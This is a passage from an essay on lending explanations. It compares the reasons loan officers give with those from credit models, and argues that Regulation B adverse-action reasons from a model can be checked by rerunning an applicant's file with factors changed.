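Another objection is that people can't reliably explain their own decisions either, so it is unfair to expect more of a model. A loan officer who says that an applicant's debts were too high may not know how much the applicant's accent influenced the decision. This is a fair argument against demanding perfect explanations from AI, and a lender could respond to it by applying the same expert and user tests to the notices its officers write.

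There are good reasons to test the model. Blattner and colleagues note that replacing human decision-makers with algorithms makes it possible to examine decisions more systematically. A lender can run the same file 28 times with different factors changed, and earlier runs won't affect the result, whereas a loan officer would remember them. A fault in the model also affects every applicant with the same combination of factors, while different officers may make different mistakes.

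Regulation B requires accurate reasons whether the decision came from a loan officer or a score. Lenders can test officers by giving different officers files that differ in one detail and comparing their decisions. This takes many officers and reveals more about the group than about any one refusal. With a model, the reasons in a single applicant's notice can be checked much more directly, so it is reasonable to insist on that check.
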